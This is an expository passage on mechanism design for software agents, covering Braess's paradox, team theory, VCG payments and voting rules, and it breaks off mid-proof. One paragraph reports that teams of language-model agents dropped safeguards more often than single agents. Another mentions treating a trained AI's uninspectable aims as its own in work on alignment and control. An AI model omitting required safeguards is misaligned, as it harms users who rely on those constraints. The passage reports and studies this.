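# Mechanism design for decentralised software agents

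## Why local goals can produce bad system outcomes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory concerned with choosing rules. A mechanism designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will lead players to produce it when each acts on its own information and for its own ends. Most game theory instead takes the rules as fixed and predicts what the players will do. The economist Leonid Hurwicz began the theory of mechanism design in the 1960s, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson refined it in the 1970s (MAA, 2007). The three shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007). *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) dates the theory's turn towards computing to work by Nisan and Ronen in 2001.

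An *agent* is a software component that chooses actions using its own information and in pursuit of its own objective. Examples include routers forwarding packets, controllers on a power grid, and language-model programs that split a job between them. An agent's *local objective* is the quantity it tries to maximise or minimise. The designer ranks outcomes of the whole system by a different measure, the *system objective*. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) gives three reasons why a designer might not run everything from the centre: the parts may not be able to communicate enough, the central processor may be too weak, or nobody may know what algorithm it should run.

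A *mechanism* is the set of rules that determines which messages or actions the agents may choose and what outcome and payments follow. In a sealed-bid auction for computing time, each agent submits one bid, and the highest bidder gets the time and pays what it bid.

*Private information* is whatever an agent knows and the designer does not. In an example from the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, Alice, Bob and Cory tell a scheduler how much each day is worth to them, and the scheduler picks the day with the highest total. If they all answer honestly, the totals are 14 for Monday, 19 for Tuesday and 16 for Wednesday, so they meet on Tuesday. But Alice values Tuesday at 8 and Wednesday at 10, and the scheduler cannot tell if she lies. If she reports 2 for Tuesday, its total falls to 13 and the meeting moves to Wednesday, which leaves her 2 better off and the group as a whole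 3 worse off.

A *side effect* (an externality in economics) is a harm or benefit to others that results from an agent's action but is left out of that agent's local objective. A router that sends a packet through a busy node slows everyone else's packets there, but its own packet's trip time doesn't include those delays.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own choice. For example, if all traffic keeps left, no driver does better by moving to the right alone. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do, which is a much stronger property. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a road network with a dominant strategy. Eighteen travellers can each avoid a road with a flat cost of 210 by taking one that costs each user 10 for every traveller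 on it, or at most 180. Avoiding the flat-cost road is therefore best for each traveller whatever the others do. Neither definition refers to the system objective, so an outcome can satisfy both and still be bad for the system.

### Six travellers and an added road

Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give an example in which six travellers go from one town to another by two routes. The left route takes a wide road and then a narrow one, and the right route takes a narrow road and then a wide one. If *x* travellers use a wide road, each is delayed by 50 + *x*; if *x* use a narrow road, each is delayed by 10*x*. With three travellers on each route, each traveller's total delay is 53 + 30 = 83, and no one can shorten their delay by switching routes.

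Now someone builds a link from the end of the right route's narrow road to the start of the left route's narrow road. The link has a short travel time of 10 + *x*. A traveller can now take the right route's narrow road, the link and then the left route's narrow road, avoiding both wide roads.

Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2001), in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, work through the first switch. A trip on the right route costs 83, with 30 for the narrow road and 53 for the wide one. A traveller on this route can replace the wide road with the link, which costs 11, and the left narrow road, which costs 40 now that it has four users. This lowers the total to 81, so the traveller switches. The three travellers on the left route took no part in this decision, but their trips now cost 93 each because their narrow road has one more user. One of them then switches to the link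 as well, because that lowers the cost of the trip to 92.

| | Left route | Shortcut | Right route | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the link | 3 pay 83 | none | 3 pay 83 | 498 |
| One traveller has switched | 3 pay 93 | 1 pays 81 | 2 pay 82 | 524 |
| Two travellers have switched | 2 pay 92 | 2 pay 92 | 2 pay 92 | 552 |

A shortcut user who went back to either old route would now have a travel time of 93, and any other change of route would take even longer. No traveller can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. All six now have a travel time of 92, up from 83 before the shortcut was added, even though every old road is still available. This is Braess's paradox, named after the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968.

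The first traveller to switch to the shortcut gains 2, while the other five lose 28 in total. The second gains 1, while the other five lose 29 in total. No traveller has a dominant strategy, because the shortcut is the best choice when the others split evenly between the old routes, but once two others are using it, a traveller on an old route does worse by switching (103, against 92 for staying).

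The link helps when few travellers use the network. A lone traveller's travel time is 61 without it and 31 with it. Two travellers also gain, since both take the shortcut and have travel times of 52 each. With three travellers, the link makes everyone worse off. All three take the shortcut and have travel times of 73, whereas without the link two of them would have had 72 and one 61. The same roads and agents can therefore give a good or bad result depending on the load, so testing such a system at low volume may not reveal problems that appear when it is scaled up.

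Agents can produce a bad system outcome even when each one optimises perfectly, as the travellers in the example do. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a theoretical paper on collaborating AI agents, gives a smaller example in which both the local and the global objective are to be minimised, and a certain choice raises the local one by 1 while lowering the global one by 1. An agent minimising the local objective rejects that choice, and searching harder only makes it do so more reliably.

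Making the local objectives add up to the system objective does not prevent bad outcomes. The designer's total of 498 or 552 is already exactly the sum of the six travellers' individual figures, and Wolpert and Tumer stress that agents that each improve their own term can still make such a total worse. The objectives need to be aligned so that a change that helps one agent also helps the total. Here, each of the first two switches helps the agent that makes it but not the total.

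### What the designer can change

A designer of this network has to decide what each agent controls and observes, how to resolve conflicts between agents, and how strongly one agent's reward depends on what the others do. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), on automated design for groups of learning agents, has a similar list (information, available actions, incentives).

In the example above, each traveller chooses one route and observes all the traffic. In a data network, agents at the routers direct the packets instead. Tao and colleagues model the example this way, which leaves only two agents with a real choice. One is at the starting router and sends traffic left or right, and the other is at the router where the link branches off.

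Limited information can also lead to bad outcomes, though this is a separate problem from side effects. Wolpert and Tumer describe two routers with one packet each and a shared link that costs *x*³ for *x* packets. A packet alone on the shared link costs 1, compared with 2 on its router's second link. Neither router knows what the other will do, so both choose the shared link, and the cost is 8 instead of the 4 it would have been on the second links. Better information could prevent that mistake, but it would not help the six travellers, who know every flow and every cost and still end at 92.

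The conflict in the network is over the narrow roads, and the only rule is that everyone may enter and everyone shares the crowding. The designer could close the link, which would restore the cost of 83 but lose the benefit in light traffic. A toll of 3 on the link works better. The first traveller to switch would then pay 84 instead of 81, and so has no reason to move. If the roads are already crowded, a shortcut user pays 95 and does better to return to an old route at 93. The other shortcut user then has a similar reason to return, so the traffic goes back to three on each route and nobody ends up paying the toll. A lone traveller can still use the link for a total of 34. Setting the right toll depends on knowing the costs. With a toll of only 1, the first traveller would still switch, paying 82 instead of 83, and the three on the left route would still pay 93. If only the travellers know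 what delay costs them, the designer has to ask them, which raises the same problem as in the example of Alice and the scheduler.

*Coupling* is the degree to which one agent's reward or best action depends on what other agents do. Some coupling comes from the roads themselves, since an extra user adds 10 to everyone else's travel time on a narrow road but only 1 on a wide one. The designer can also add coupling through the rewards. If each traveller's objective were the total travel time for all six, the first traveller to consider switching would see a loss of 26 instead of a gain of 2, and would stay put. In simulations of this network, Tao and colleagues rewarded routers for the trip times of all packets, and the routers learned to leave the link unused. In large systems, however, thousands of other agents affect the total, so each agent can barely detect its own contribution. One remedy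 is the difference objective, which subtracts from the total what it would have been without the agent.

### Objectives the designer writes and objectives the agents bring

A designer can make the total each traveller's objective only if the traveller is a program that the designer can edit. This excludes human drivers and programs that belong to other companies. The distinction recurs throughout the subject, and much confusion comes from applying a result from one case to the other without noticing.

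In the first situation, the designer writes the agents' objectives. Wolpert and Tumer's 1999 survey notes that the designer can set the agents' "entire 'psychology'", so rules that elicit honesty, such as auctions, become unnecessary. The designer instead has to find local objectives that serve the system when the agents pursue them together. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects this task to reinforcement learning, in which software is trained by reward. Writing a reward function for one agent is mechanism design with a single player. With several agents, the problem is harder because the designer gets an equilibrium of the rewards rather than an optimum.

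Designers who write their agents' objectives can still write them badly. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single language-model agents with teams that divided up the same job. On a news recommendation task, 30 of 50 single-agent runs combined a language model with hard-coded safeguards, while 37 of 50 team runs relied on a language model with no explicit guardrails. The paper attributes this side effect to the division of work, because each sub-agent handles a narrow piece and constraints missing from the description of that piece tend to be lost.

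In the second situation, the agents arrive with their own objectives and the designer writes only the rules. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) divides those rules into a decision rule, which restricts the possible outcomes, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments, rewards or penalties. The agents hold private information and may profit from misreporting it. Tolls are also harder to use. A designer who writes the agents' objectives can set a toll at any level because it is only a number in a formula, but when the agents represent rival owners, the toll is a real payment, and an owner who dislikes the bill may withdraw. Paccagnan's *Distributed control and game design: From strategic agents to programmable machines* (2018) makes the same distinction in its subtitle and uses different methods for each situation.

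Real systems can fall between two cases, one where the designer writes the agents' objectives and one where the agents bring their own. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a designer who controls some of the agents and uses them to influence the rest. A harder case is an AI system whose developer trained it but cannot tell by inspection what its aims are. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat such aims as by-products of training. The developer tried to write the objective but has to deal with the agent as though it had brought its own.

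### What different kinds of evidence can answer

A theorem establishes what follows if its assumptions hold, while a simulation shows what particular learning rules do inside a model. A controlled experiment shows how a particular kind of agent responds when the experimenter changes one thing. Field observation shows what happened in a working system with all its complications.

In the 18-traveller network, theory predicts that all 18 will take the route with the shortcut, at a travel cost of 360 each, compared with 300 if the shortcut did not exist. In an earlier laboratory study by Rapoport and colleagues, with 18 people playing 40 rounds, an average of 14.8 took that route. Goodyear and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms for comparison, which averaged just under 14. Their language-model agents, built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, averaged between 4.7 and 17.7, depending on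 how the prompt presented the history of play. The average was lowest when the prompt gave a full transcript that included everyone's choices and the agent's own payoffs, and highest when it gave a short summary of the agent's own choices and how much it had lost by not taking the best route.

The rules, costs and model were the same throughout. Only the presentation of the past differed, which the equilibrium analysis does not include. In this network, the summaries that brought play closer to equilibrium generally left the agents with lower payoffs.

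## Theorems on what each agent should control and observe

The six travellers in the road network know every flow and every cost, but in most systems the relevant facts are scattered and nobody has them all. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, treated this as the central problem of economics. A factory manager knows which machine is idle this morning, and a shipper knows which boat is about to sail half empty. Hayek argued that a planning office cannot get such facts from statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in the ways that matter. He concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

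The person making a decision also needs to know how events elsewhere affect it, but Hayek thought they needed very little of this information. When a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users all over the world economise on tin without needing to know which happened.

Hayek had no way to measure "very little", but Hurwicz supplied one in 1960 with a formal model of communication. *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (Mount and Reiter, 1974) summarises the model. Each agent starts out knowing only what it has, what it can do and what it wants. The agents then exchange messages in rounds. An agent's next message may depend only on the messages so far and on what it knew at the start. Hurwicz called this condition privacy, although an agent may reveal whatever it likes. When the exchange ends, a fixed rule turns the final messages into an outcome. Both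 a market and a central planning board fit this description, so a theorist can compare them by how much their participants have to communicate.

Early work on such processes ignored incentives, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, and assumed that agents follow the rules honestly. Getting self-interested agents to report truthfully generally requires larger messages, as Reiter and Reichelstein (1988) showed for Nash equilibrium in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*.

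### How small the messages can be

A hypothetical announcer proposes an outcome with some supporting figures. Each agent checks the proposal against its own private information and accepts or objects. The announcer succeeds if acceptance by every agent proves that the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. The size of the message space is the number of figures the announcer needs. Finding an efficient outcome takes at least as much communication as checking one, so any lower limit on the announcer's communication also applies to every process that finds an efficient outcome.

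In a market, the announcer gives prices and trades. With *K* agents and *L* goods, there are *L* − 1 relative prices, and *L* − 1 traded quantities for each agent except the last, whose trades follow from the others'. The total is *K*(*L* − 1) numbers, or 900 for 100 agents and 10 goods. Hurwicz, and Mount and Reiter independently, proved that no process satisfying privacy can guarantee efficiency with fewer. *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely* (Jordan, 1982) proves that the market is the only process that achieves this with so few numbers, provided that no agent may end up worse off than it began and that some regularity conditions hold. Fully describing all 100 agents would take 1,900 numbers in the simple family of preferences on which these proofs rely, and no finite list would be enough for richer preferences.

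A real number has infinitely many digits, so an agent could interleave the digits of ten numbers and send them as one. Mount and Reiter rule this out with a continuity condition, without which the market's message space is no longer the smallest. In *On the informational size of message spaces*, Walker found that their result holds under some definitions of informational size, including the one Walker considers best, but fails under others.

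The economic assumptions matter more for software. The market result requires finely divisible goods, preferences under which mixtures are at least as good as extremes, and no side effects. Jobs, licences and processor slots often cannot be divided. Hurwicz gave an example in which a side effect makes efficiency impossible without larger messages. The delays that travellers cause each other on a narrow road are also side effects.

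In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) proved that any communication that always finds the most valuable allocation of indivisible items must also reveal prices that support it. With two agents and *L* items, this means a price for every non-empty bundle, 2<sup>*L*</sup> − 1 in all. The theorem holds even if every agent is honest.

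An example with two items shows why. Suppose the first agent values item A at 3, item B at 4 and the pair at 10, while the second values A at 6, B at 7 and the pair at 10. Every division of the items is worth 10 in total, so the announcer can propose giving both to the first agent. To prove that this is efficient, the announcer has to show that the first agent would lose at least 6 by giving up A, at least 7 by giving up B and at least 10 by giving up both. The second agent would gain exactly these amounts, so the announcer has to state all three figures exactly. With 30 items there are more than a billion such figures.

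Machines now routinely send a billion numbers, which Nisan and Segal thought was beyond any human or machine. At eight bytes each, the numbers take up less than nine gigabytes, but each additional item doubles the total. With two agents, giving every item to the higher bidder secures at least half the achievable value. Any guarantee better than half requires, in the worst case, a number of bits that also grows exponentially with the number of items. The minimum is about 19 megabytes for 30 items and about 15 petabytes for 60.

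These limits apply when the designer knows nothing about the agents' values in advance. If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never makes an agent drop another, then *L* prices suffice and agents can find them with a manageable amount of communication. A designer who decides what counts as an item can therefore bundle tasks that are valuable only in combination. Diminishing returns alone are not enough for exact efficiency, but allocating items one at a time to the agent with the highest current value for each still secures half of the best total. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extended the argument about prices to many goals other than efficiency.

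### Teams that share a goal

Hurwicz's theorems give the amount of communication that an efficient outcome requires, but they don't show which facts are worth sending when agents can't communicate that much. Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* addresses this question. In a *team*, all agents have the same goal and the same initial beliefs, and differ only in what they observe and which actions they control. The designer gives each agent, in advance, a rule that maps its observations to its actions. The best set of rules has the highest expected payoff.

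Suppose a job arrives that either of two agents could do. The team earns 1 if exactly one agent takes the job and that agent is idle, and 0 otherwise. Each agent is idle with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and sees only its own state. A busy agent should never take the job, so the designer only has to decide what an idle agent does.

| Who is idle (probability 1/4 each) | Either agent takes the job if idle | Only the first agent takes it, if idle | First agent sends one bit |
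|---|---|---|---|
| Both | fails, both take it | succeeds | succeeds |
| First only | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Second only | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Neither | fails | fails | fails |
| Chance of success | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

No local rule, even a randomised one, has a better than 1/2 chance of success. If idle agents take the job with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance is (*p* + *q* − *pq*)/2, which never exceeds 1/2. Now suppose the first agent sends one bit to report whether it is idle. The first agent takes the job if it is idle, and otherwise the second takes it if idle. This fails only when both agents are busy, in which case no rule could succeed. The bit raises the chance of success to 3/4, the same as with full information, so it is worth sending whenever it costs less than a quarter of the job's value. A reply from the second agent would not improve on this. A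 dispatcher that collected both states and issued orders would also reach 3/4, but with more messages.

Agents can sometimes do as well with partial information as with full information. *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, by Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, gives an example in which the world is in one of three states. One agent can tell only whether it is the first state, and the other only whether it is the third. The best local rules give an expected loss of 0.3, and full information could not lower it, because each agent's best action depends only on the distinction it can make. In the job example, however, the second agent's best action depends on something only the first can see.

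A market reaches its efficient outcome after prices finish adjusting, but a team may have to act sooner. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, used team theory to compare price messages with demand messages in that situation.

Improving one agent's rule at a time until no single change helps can leave a designer with rules that are not the best available. Suppose two agents earn 2 if both use channel A, 1 if both use channel B and nothing otherwise. If both start on channel B, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay there. Radner found conditions under which this does not happen. As Mahajan and colleagues explain, it is enough that no agent's action affects what another observes and that the loss is a smooth, strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function of the actions. If the uncertainty is also Gaussian, the observations are linear and the loss is quadratic,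 each agent's best rule is a linear function of what it observes, plus a constant, so the designer has only a few coefficients to choose.

### Why a shared goal does not make the design easy

Radner's conditions fail in most engineered systems, because one component's action changes what another observes. *Game theory, learning, and control systems* (Shamma, 2019) gives the example of a power grid whose users produce, consume and store electricity, and where no user has full information or full authority.

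Some control theorists had conjectured that linear rules would remain best in such systems as long as the dynamics were linear, the objective quadratic and the random variables Gaussian. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, refuted this with an example in which two agents each act once. A number *x*₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first agent sees *x*₀ exactly and can shift it by any amount *u*₁. The second agent sees the shifted number *x*₁ through noise with standard deviation 1 and has to guess it. The team tries to minimise the expected value of *k*²*u*₁² plus the square of the second agent's error.

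With σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the usual test case, the best linear rules have an average cost of about 0.96. Suppose the first agent instead moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The average squared shift is about 10.1, which adds 0.404 to the cost. The second agent then only has to tell 5 from −5 through noise of size 1. It almost never gets this wrong, so the total cost stays at about 0.404, less than half that of the best linear rules. Later researchers reduced the cost to about 0.167 by using rules with more steps.

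In this design, the first agent's action both changes the number and lets the second agent learn what it is. Control theorists call the second effect *signalling*. It generally destroys the bowl shape on which Radner's result depends, so improving one rule at a time may again end in a trap. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, showed that even with two agents that each act once, a pair of rules that neither can improve alone must satisfy two coupled nonlinear integral equations, which they solved numerically.

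The problem would have been trivial if the second agent had also seen *x*₀, because the first could then have done nothing and the second could have named *x*₀, with no loss. Ho and Chu turned this into a general condition, which Mahajan and colleagues describe. Whenever one agent's action can affect what a second agent observes, the second must also know everything the first knew. Under this condition, linear rules are again optimal in the linear, quadratic and Gaussian case. This is one of the few theorems that directly identify which observations a designer should pass on, and to whom.

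In a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, several agents act step by step on a shared state, each receives its own incomplete observations, and all earn the same reward. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein (2002) proved that, with just two agents, deciding whether any set of rules reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. This means that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. For a single agent with incomplete observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is no harder than NEXP-complete and is widely believed to be easier. If the single agent sees the whole state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

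The number of possible rules grows rapidly with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions at every step and receive one of two observations between steps. A rule has to specify an action for every possible history of observations. For three steps there are 128 rules per agent and 16,384 pairs. For five steps there are about 2 billion rules per agent and more than 10<sup>18</sup> pairs. A lone agent can avoid most of this by summarising its history as a set of probabilities for the current state. An agent in a team also has to allow for what its teammates may have seen, and therefore for what they may do. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a result of Tsitsiklis and Athans that finding the best rules is NP-hard in general, even when each agent acts only once.

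These are worst cases, and some patterns of sharing are much easier to handle. Mahajan and colleagues describe a method for agents that share all their observations and actions after a delay. The designer imagines a coordinator who sees only the information all the agents have in common and gives each agent a rule for using its recent private observations. The coordinator is a single decision-maker, so the standard methods for one agent apply. No actual coordinator is needed, because every agent can work out the instructions from the shared record. A shorter delay leaves each agent with less private information and makes the rules simpler.

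### When more information hurts

It seems to follow that designers should let agents observe as much as their resources allow. David Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) proved something close to this for a lone decision-maker. It showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when someone with the first could imitate the second by adding noise. If obtaining extra information uses no resources, it therefore never hurts a lone decision-maker who uses it well, since they can always ignore it. The same is true for a team, because the designer can keep the old rules.

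Extra information can leave agents with separate objectives worse off. If the link in the road network existed but none of the six travellers knew about it, each would have a travel time of 83. Telling all six would raise that to 92. Telling a team of six would do no harm, because the team's designer could write a rule that leaves the link unused in heavy traffic. Six separate travellers could each promise to ignore the link, but each would gain by breaking the promise.

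In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that disclosure can also do harm by destroying insurance, if the information arrives too early. Say two owners each have a server with 100 units of capacity. Exactly one server will fail tonight, and each is equally likely to be the one. An owner with *c* units gets a benefit of √*c*. If the owners agree beforehand to split the surviving capacity equally, each gets 50 units and a benefit of about 7.1. But if, before they sign, a reliable forecast names the server that will fail, the owner of the other server will refuse to share. That owner then gets a benefit of 10 and the other gets nothing, for an average of 5. Both owners would therefore have voted against publishing the forecast if asked before it came out.

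When agents have different owners, the designer has to work out the equilibrium that disclosure would produce before deciding what to disclose. This equilibrium may not reliably predict the behaviour of language-model agents, because their choices in disclosure experiments can depend on how a prompt presents the information.

### Where to draw the boundaries

All of these theorems assume a given set of agents. Someone must first decide how to divide the system into agents, and the best-known advice on that comes from outside mechanism design.

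In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon observed that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their parts interact strongly within clusters and weakly between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. Over a short period, one can study a room without considering the others, and over a long period, one needs to know only each room's average temperature. For software, this suggests putting components that interact heavily in the same agent, so that only weak interactions cross agent boundaries.

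Simon and Albert Ando proved in 1961 that the approximation works for linear systems if the links between clusters are weak enough. But the parts of such a system follow fixed laws, as temperatures do, and don't choose actions or pursue objectives. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the loss a badly placed boundary can cause when the parts are agents. The link's influence looks weak when the first traveller to use it gains only 2 on a trip of 83, but the switching that follows adds 54 to the total. In the job example, the two agents' states don't influence each other. The agents affect each other only through the payoff, which a map of physical interactions would leave out.

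David Parnas proposed a different criterion, *information hiding*, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He compared two designs for a program that produces an alphabetical index. The first had a module for each processing step, and every module relied on how the program stored lines of text in memory. The second kept the storage format inside a single module, and the other modules could access the text only through a fixed set of functions. Changing the format would mean rewriting every module in the first design but only one in the second. Parnas concluded that each module should hide a design decision that is likely to change.

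This advice concerns what programmers need to know while they write and revise a system, whereas team theory concerns what information agents need while it runs. The two can conflict. If the agents in the job example hide their states completely, the team loses a quarter of the jobs. Exposing one bit recovers all of those jobs and still conceals why the first agent is busy, how it schedules its work and how its programmers might later change either. Team theory can calculate the value of that bit because the example specifies a payoff and probabilities. Parnas's criterion specifies neither, so two competent designers who disagree about which decisions are likely to change will draw different boundaries, and no calculation can settle which designer is right.

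## Theorems on resolving conflicts between agents with private information

Wherever a designer draws the boundaries between agents, some will compete for the same processor or disagree about a shared setting. Settling these conflicts depends on the agents' private information, which an agent may gain by misreporting, as Alice could with the scheduler.

### Asking agents directly

A designer could settle conflicts with an auction, a vote, a series of offers or a procedure nobody has invented yet. The *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to check them all. In a *direct mechanism*, each agent reports its private information. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism with an equilibrium in which every agent reports honestly and the outcomes are the same.

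Suppose agents A, B and C compete for one processor slot, which is worth 9 to A, 6 to B and 4 to C. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each agent knows its own value and thinks the others' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. *Computational-Mechanism Design* (Dash, Jennings and Parkes, 2003) gives the equilibrium for such auctions. With three agents, each bids two-thirds of its value, so A bids 6, B bids 4 and C bids about 2.7. A wins and pays 6.

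Now the designer replaces the auction with a program that asks each agent for its value and bids two-thirds of that amount for it. If A reported 7.5, the program would bid 5. But if A expected to do better with a bid of 5 than with a bid of 6, it would have bid 5 in the original auction, and 6 would not have been its equilibrium choice. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new, direct mechanism. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, argue more generally that an agent with a reason to lie to the direct mechanism would have had a reason to lie to itself in the original one. If the agents had dominant strategies in the original mechanism, honesty is a dominant strategy in the direct one.

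The principle is most useful for proving that a goal can't be reached, because if no direct mechanism with honest reporting reaches it, no other mechanism does either. It is less useful as advice on what to build. Dash and colleagues point out that it ignores computation, since the centre has to do all the computing and each agent has to report everything relevant it knows, which for 30 indivisible items could mean a billion values. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, adds that although honesty is guaranteed to be an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, there may be others.

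### Charging agents for the loss they cause

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism makes honest reporting a dominant strategy and chooses the best outcome. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss it causes the others. That loss is the best total the others could have had without the agent, minus the total they get at the chosen outcome.

| Agent | Value of slot | Others' best total without it | Others' total at the chosen outcome | Payment | Net gain |
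|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

To see why A should report honestly, start with its payoff, which is its true value for the outcome minus its payment. Substituting the formula for the payment gives

A's true value for the outcome + the others' reported value for it − the others' best total without A.

A's report has no effect on the last term, which is calculated as if A were absent. A therefore does best when the outcome maximises the sum of the first two terms. The mechanism maximises A's *reported* value plus the others' reported values, which is the same sum when A is honest. A false report either leaves the outcome unchanged or changes it to one that is no better for A. This holds even if the other agents report dishonestly or irrationally, so honesty is a dominant strategy and not merely an equilibrium.

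In the example, A gets the slot for 6 if it reports anything above 6. If it reports less than 6, it loses the slot and the gain of 3. B could win only by reporting more than 9, and would then pay 9 for a slot worth 6 to it. Each agent in effect faces a menu with two items: the slot at a certain price, or no slot and no payment. The other agents' reports determine this menu, and the agent's own report cannot change it. Burkov and Enaleev, two Soviet control theorists whose work Novikov describes, proved in 1985 that a mechanism is truthful exactly when it gives each agent its best item from such a menu.

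The same formula fixes the meeting scheduler. Bob and Cory together would get 14 from Monday but 11 from Tuesday, so Alice pays 3 for the move to Tuesday and is left with 5. If she lies to get Wednesday, which is worth 6 to the other two, she pays 8 and is left with 2.

The argument assumes that each agent knows its own value, can pay, and cares only about that value minus its payment, with money counting at a constant rate (*quasi-linear* preferences). It also assumes that the mechanism finds the true optimum. When agents bid on combinations of items, finding it is NP-hard, and Dash and colleagues note that the centre has to solve the problem once for the outcome and once more for each agent's payment. If the centre uses an approximation instead, an agent may do better with a false report than an honest one, because the approximation can miss the optimum. Running the calculation across a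 network, or letting one agent bid under several names, causes further problems.

### Votes without payments

Many systems have no payments, which makes truthful rules much harder to find. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a rule can reach at least three outcomes and agents may rank them in any order, the only truthful rules are dictatorships, in which one agent always gets its favourite. With only two outcomes, majority voting is truthful because a vote can only help the option it names.

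A case with two agents and three configurations, X, Y and Z, shows the difficulty a third outcome creates. Suppose a truthful rule can select any of the three. It must then choose X whenever both agents rank X first. Some pair of reports leads to X, and the agents can switch from those reports, one at a time, to ones that rank X first. If either switch made the rule choose another configuration, an agent that truly ranked X first would do better to give the old report, so the rule would not be truthful.

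Suppose agent A ranks X first, Z second and Y last. Agent B's menu must include X, since B can get X by also putting it first. A truthful rule cannot give B a menu that includes Y but not Z. If it did, and B ranked Z first, Y second and X last, B would get Y, which is A's last choice. A could get Z, its second choice, by pretending that Z is its favourite, because both agents would then put Z first. Similar arguments leave only two kinds of rule. Either B's menu always contains only A's favourite, which makes A the dictator, or it always contains every option, which makes B the dictator.

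Payments get around the theorem because a designer can put a different price on each outcome. Under VCG, every agent can choose any outcome at a price, and the prices are set so that all honest agents choose the same one.

The other solution is to rely on knowing something about the agents' preferences. Suppose three agents share a polling interval of between 0 and 100 seconds, and their ideal intervals are 10, 20 and 60. Their preferences are *single-peaked* if each agent likes an interval less the further it is from the agent's ideal in either direction. If the system takes the average, 30, the agent that wants 60 can report 100 and raise the result to about 43. If it takes the median, 20, that agent can't gain by misreporting, because any report of 20 or more leaves the median unchanged and a lower one moves it further from 60.

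Moulin proved that a rule is truthful, efficient and treats all agents alike if and only if it takes the median of the agents' reports and some fixed numbers, one fewer than there are agents. With three agents, fixing 0 and 100 gives the ordinary median, and fixing 0 twice gives the lowest report. The method doesn't carry over easily to several linked settings. If three agents divide a budget of 10 among three services, and their ideal divisions are (5, 5, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5), the median for each service is 5, so the total is 15.

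Single-peaked preferences also allow a truthful way to share capacity. Suppose a link can carry 12 units and three agents want 2, 6 and 9. If the system scales all requests down in proportion, the agent that wants 6 gets about 4.2, but it can get exactly 6 by asking for 11. Sprumont proved in 1991 that only one rule for this problem is truthful, efficient and even-handed. When capacity is short, the rule sets a common cap and gives each agent the smaller of its request and the cap. Here the cap is 5 and the shares are 2, 5 and 5, and the two agents at the cap gain nothing by asking for more.

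### What happens to the money

If the designer of the slot auction divides A's payment of 6 equally among the three agents, B has a reason to report 8 instead of 6, because that raises A's payment to 8 and B's refund from 2 to about 2.7. Paying the money to an outsider keeps the agents' reports truthful but leaves them with less money as a group. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, rejected this kind of payment for their software agents partly for that reason.

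*Budget balance* means that payments among the agents sum to zero. Green and Laffont showed in the 1970s that it is incompatible with efficiency and truthfulness if agents' values can vary freely. They first proved that essentially only VCG payments lead agents to report truthfully when the chosen outcome is efficient. The only change the designer can make is to add to an agent's payment any amount that depends solely on the others' reports.

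For two agents and one slot, a little arithmetic completes the proof. Call the reports *a* and *b*. The designer can choose any function *f*(*b*) to add to A's payment and any function *g*(*a*) to add to B's. Under the VCG formula, the winner pays the lower of the two reports, min(*a*, *b*), and the other agent pays nothing. With the additions, the payments sum to min(*a*, *b*) + *f*(*b*) + *g*(*a*), so budget balance requires

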